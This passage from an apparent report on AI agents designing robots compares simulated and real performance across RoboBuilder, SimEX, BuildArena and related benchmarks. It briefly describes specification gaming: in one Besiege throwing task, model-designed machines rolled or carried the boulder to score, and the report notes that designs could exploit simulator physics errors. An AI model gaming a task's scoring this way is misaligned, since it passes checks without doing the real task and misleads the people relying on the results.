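Only designs that crossed in simulation count here, so each has a simulation score of 1 if a crossing scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The gap is the average drop in score from simulation to reality. This is the definition given at the start for policies, applied here to a body and its program together.

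The measure does not count designs that fail in simulation but would have crossed in reality. A simulator that rejected everything except one very safe car could have a gap of zero and still be little use to a designer.

### None of the first 15

The first simulator used public data about the parts. It modeled each part's shape and mass correctly, reduced motor torque as speed rose, and included a copy of every course. Fifteen of the agents' initial designs passed in this simulator. Nehme and colleagues built all 15 and ran them 44 times in total, but none crossed. The gap was therefore 100%, although with only 15 designs the true success rate could have been as high as about 22%.

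The simulator had treated the robots' parts as if they were held firmly together. In the videos, long frames sagged until their joints separated, gears lifted away from each other, loads shifted on slopes, and tires slipped on boards they should have gripped.

Some of the simulator's numbers were also wrong. It assumed that a friction pin, a small peg that joins two beams and resists turning, could hold a torque of 24.5 newton-millimetres, but the measured value was 4.5. At the assumed value, an 8-cm arm on one such pin could carry about 31 grams at its tip, whereas a real one can carry only about 6 grams.

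### How an agent corrected the simulator

Nehme and colleagues asked an agent running on Opus 5.5 to correct the simulator. It first requested simple measurements of the parts. A brick on a course board started to slide when the board was tilted to 23 degrees, which gives a friction coefficient of tan 23° = 0.42. A small car also slid at 23 degrees in one orientation, but at only 15 degrees in another, so no single coefficient describes its grip.

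Other measurements showed that the frames came apart because their joints held much less weight when it hung to the side. A joint on two studs (the bumps on top of a brick) held about 214 grams when the weight pulled straight down, but 35 to 47 grams peeled it open when the weight hung 105 mm to the side.

The agent then compared videos of real runs with simulations of the same runs at matching times. It changed parameters and added missing physics, one change at a time. The researchers had set some of the videos aside for validation, and the agent kept a change only if it reproduced the results in the training videos and also held for the validation videos. These are some of the corrections:

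| Observation | Correction | Kind of model error |
|---|---|---|
| The battery box came off on a steep ramp | Joints separate under overload or impact | Missing effect |
| The battery stack peeled off on the steps | Joints peel open gradually | Missing effect |
| The motor whined but the wheels never turned | Loosely fitted gears slip | Missing effect |
| Robots ran at lower speeds under load | The battery's voltage sags | Missing effect |
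| Tires slipped on the boards | A separate grip value for each type of tire | Parameter error |
| Friction pins turned too easily | 4.5 newton-millimetres instead of 24.5 | Parameter error |

The corrected simulator predicted the outcome of 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of the 10 validation runs. This test slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy, because the validation runs were also used to decide which changes to keep. The videos came from one fixed camera per course and contained no force measurements, so other parameter values might fit them equally well.

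### The corrected simulator on new designs

The benchmark itself was a better test, because the agents created its designs after the corrections. The researchers gave each robot up to three tries and counted a single crossing as success:

| Level | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 30 (77%) | 23% |
| 2 | 28 | 19 (68%) | 32% |
| 3 | 19 | 8 (42%) | 58% |
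| All | 86 | 57 (66%) | 34% |

The gap fell from 100% to 34%, though the two figures come from different robots. Weak joints now failed in the simulator, so the agents had a reason to build stronger ones.

The gap could be larger at level 3 even if the simulator is just as accurate there. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of good designs and 90% of bad ones. If 20 of 100 candidate designs would cross the real obstacle, the simulator passes, on average, 18 of those and 8 of the 80 bad ones, so 31% of the designs it passes fail in reality. On a harder obstacle that only 5 of 100 would cross, it passes an average of 4.5 good designs and 9.5 bad ones, so 68% fail. This is the selection effect from the earlier example of 1,000 policies, applied to pass-or-fail results.

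At levels 1 and 2, 68% of individual tries succeeded, but only 73% of the robots crossed at least once in three tries. If each try had had an independent 68% chance of success, about 97% of the robots would have crossed at least once. Most failures were therefore repeatable, and came from the design, the course or the way someone had assembled the robot. Nehme and colleagues built each design only once, so they could not separate a bad design from a bad build.

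The reported causes include uneven assembly, overly tight gear trains, bending, timing and parts working loose. The corrected simulator still treats every part as rigid, so it can show a joint opening but not a beam bending.

In another test, four agents each designed a single robot, with a 3D-printed structure, for all ten level-1 obstacles. The researchers tried every robot on every obstacle, including those the simulator predicted it would fail to cross. The robots made 19 of 40 crossings in simulation and 19 of 40 in reality. The totals matched partly by coincidence, because two robots crossed one more obstacle than predicted and the other two crossed one fewer.

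### Repairing a robot after it fails

When a robot failed at level 1 or 2, Nehme and colleagues sent the videos back to the agent that had designed it. The repair went as follows:

1. The agent compares the videos with the simulation and records when they diverge, which part is involved, and whether the fault lies in the design, the simulator or the build.
2. It may edit its own copy of the simulator, by changing at most two parameters, adding one and altering up to 150 lines of code. An automatic check accepts the edit only if the failed robot now fails in simulation as it did on the course.
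3. If the videos leave a parameter uncertain, the agent gives a range for it.
4. The agent redesigns the robot with a fresh allowance of simulations. The new design has to pass the usual test, and then at least three of five further simulations with parameters drawn from those ranges and random changes to the motors' speed, torque and starting phase.
5. The researchers build the new robot and test it on the same course.

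In one case, Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels for the level-2 bumps. The robot crossed them in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. After watching the video, the agent lowered the simulated friction of hard plastic on the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot got stuck in the same way. The agent then replaced the wheels with whegs (rotating legs that turn like wheels), driven through worm gears, and the new robot crossed the real bumps.

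The repair fixed 13 of the 18 failures. Four of the other redesigned robots failed again, and in the remaining case the agent found no redesign that passed the extra simulations. Among robots that had passed in simulation at levels 1 and 2, the share that crossed the physical course rose from 73% (49 of 67) to 93% (62 of 67). When a robot had failed partway across, the agents usually replaced its mechanism, and all seven robots changed in this way crossed. When a robot had barely started, they usually adjusted the existing machine, which worked in five of seven cases.

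The 93% measures recovery from a known failure, because the agent had watched its earlier robot fail on the same course. It does not predict how many robots would cross a new obstacle on the first attempt.

It is also unclear how much the videos helped, because the experiment did not include second attempts without them. The repair fixed 13 of 18 failures, or 72%, almost the same as the 73% success rate of the original designs. A second attempt without video might have done nearly as well, although the failed tasks were probably harder than average.

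The simulator corrections may have contributed little to the gains. *RoboBuilder* describes four accepted corrections: the friction on the bumps, a tire's grip on a glossy wall, and two changes to how wheels touch a rope. Only the robot for the bumps crossed after its redesign. The paper attributes the gains mainly to redesigning after watching the failure, and does not separate out how much the corrections contributed. Nobody checked these corrections against videos of other robots, so they did not improve the agents' shared simulator.

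Sensors might have prevented some of the failures, since a robot that could detect a slipping wheel could back up and try again.

### Correcting a simulator for a robot that stays the same

An agent can correct a simulator more easily if the robot's body does not change. In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write control programs for a two-armed robot that moved plates, folded a towel and scanned barcodes. The agent first builds a rough simulation of the workspace and uses it to develop a library of general skills. It then gets five trials on the real robot, which take about ten minutes per task.

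After each trial, the system replays the same program in simulation. If the result differs in a way that matters, the agent edits the simulator until the replay matches, then tests four possible repairs in the edited simulator before using the robot again. The agent does not have to choose the repair with the best simulated score and can discount a test it considers unrealistic.

The final programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real attempts, compared with 2 of 30 for programs developed only in simulation and 3 of 30 for programs improved only through the five real trials. The simulator was therefore useful even though programs developed in it rarely worked on the robot at first.

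Hu and colleagues also measured the benefit of returning to the simulator between real trials, which *RoboBuilder* did not. They used a second simulator in place of the real robot. On the barcode tasks, the full method succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 58% for a version that started with the same skills but repaired programs directly from each trial, without going back to the simulator. With three other language models, the full method again did better, by 12 to 27 percentage points. The comparison combines the effects of correcting the simulator and of testing several repairs in it, so the share of the benefit due to better physics is again unknown.

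The simulator in *SimEX* only has to be roughly right for one robot in one workspace, and a repair changes only software. In *RoboBuilder*, building and testing the 18 redesigned robots took an estimated 35 hours, or about two hours each. People still have to assemble the robots in *RoboBuilder* and reset the scene between trials in *SimEX*.

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) describes a more selective use of simulation. Its agent builds or modifies a simulator to answer a specific question, such as whether an arm's path avoids an obstruction, and then tests the revised program on the robot. If the robot's behavior differs from the simulation in a way that affects the decision, the agent reconsiders both the program and the simulation's assumptions. It can also abandon the simulator and continue with the real robot.

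### Designs that pass but cannot exist

A simulated design can also fail before anyone tests it if nobody can build it. The language-model system in *Bridging Language and Physics* designs flexible robots that bend when motors pull on tendons. It produced 15 designs for each of 14 simulated tasks, such as catching an object or crawling through a tunnel. After training, 96.2% of the designs counted as valid in simulation and 26.7% completed their task.

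Some of the successful designs were physically impossible. Simulated tendons could run straight through parts of the robot's body, and simulated motors could be far more powerful for their size than almost any real motor. The researchers built three robots, all for tasks in which a large base left room for the motors. They compared the real and simulated movements by eye and reported no success rates, so there is no measured gap to compare with the 34% in *RoboBuilder*. They also did not use the real results to correct the simulator or the designs.

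*RoboBuilder* avoids most of these impossible designs by restricting what an agent can submit. A program rejects any robot that uses parts not in stock, has parts overlapping by more than 0.3 mm, or has a motor cable that does not reach its plug. These checks stop an agent from inventing a stronger motor, but not from exploiting errors in the simulated physics.

The flexible arm in *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* had almost no sim-to-real gap. It had a fixed body designed by people, and the researchers think its softness also helped by absorbing small errors.

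### Benchmarks that stop at the simulator

Most benchmarks for machine design don't involve building a physical machine. Two use *Besiege*, a video game in which players assemble machines from standard parts. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), language models design machines that drive, throw, lift or fly, and the machines are scored in the game. The researchers also used these scores as rewards to train a model further, which improved the best machine it found. For the throwing task, they had to add rules against machines that rolled or carried the boulder instead of throwing it. They could write those rules because they recognized the trick, but a machine that benefits from an error in the game's physics may look reasonable.

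Xia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *BuildArena*, had language models build vehicles, bridges and rockets in the same game, *Besiege*, with 64 attempts per model and task. GPT-5 built a working bridge in 86% of attempts at the easiest level and 11% at the hardest. To let the models build through text, the researchers wrote a program that reproduces the game's construction rules. It placed the parts of a 49-block machine within about two millionths of a game unit of their positions in the game, but this close match isn't evidence of how real bridges would behave.

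When Xia and colleagues let models learn from failed attempts at the easiest bridge, all the models succeeded within five rounds. The feedback and the final test both came from the game, so the models could have improved through better engineering or through better knowledge of the game. In *RoboBuilder*, the final test of a repair takes place on the physical course.

*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 systems on 200 objects, from toys to complete machines, using geometric checks, simulated motion and judgments by other models. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9 out of 100 for avoiding collisions between parts but only 19.2 for objects that work when moved in simulation. The other leading models had similar scores. Describing the required functions in the prompt raised the score for working objects by an average of 12 points, so part of the problem was an incomplete request. These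 results show that models' designs can fail to work even in simulation, before they face real physical conditions.

All three papers acknowledge that their scores do not establish real engineering ability. Such benchmarks are still a cheap way to find designs that fail even under simplified physics. They are less reliable for ranking models that do well, as the results from *RoboBuilder* suggest:

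| Agent | Tasks passed in simulation (of 30) | Real crossings before repair |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 24 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 14 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 11 |

Opus 5.5 leads in simulation and GPT-6 Astra on the real courses. The differences among the top three are too small to rank them reliably, but a benchmark without hardware would have produced only the simulation results.

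The main score in *RoboBuilder* also comes from simulation. Half of it depends on two further tasks, in which agents make the lightest and the fastest robot that still passes, with 50 simulations for each. The agents typically cut a robot's mass by 30% to 48%, largely by removing structure it did not need for the simulated obstacle. Nobody has built these robots, but they probably have less strength to spare than the ones the researchers tested, so their sim-to-real gap may well be larger than 34%.
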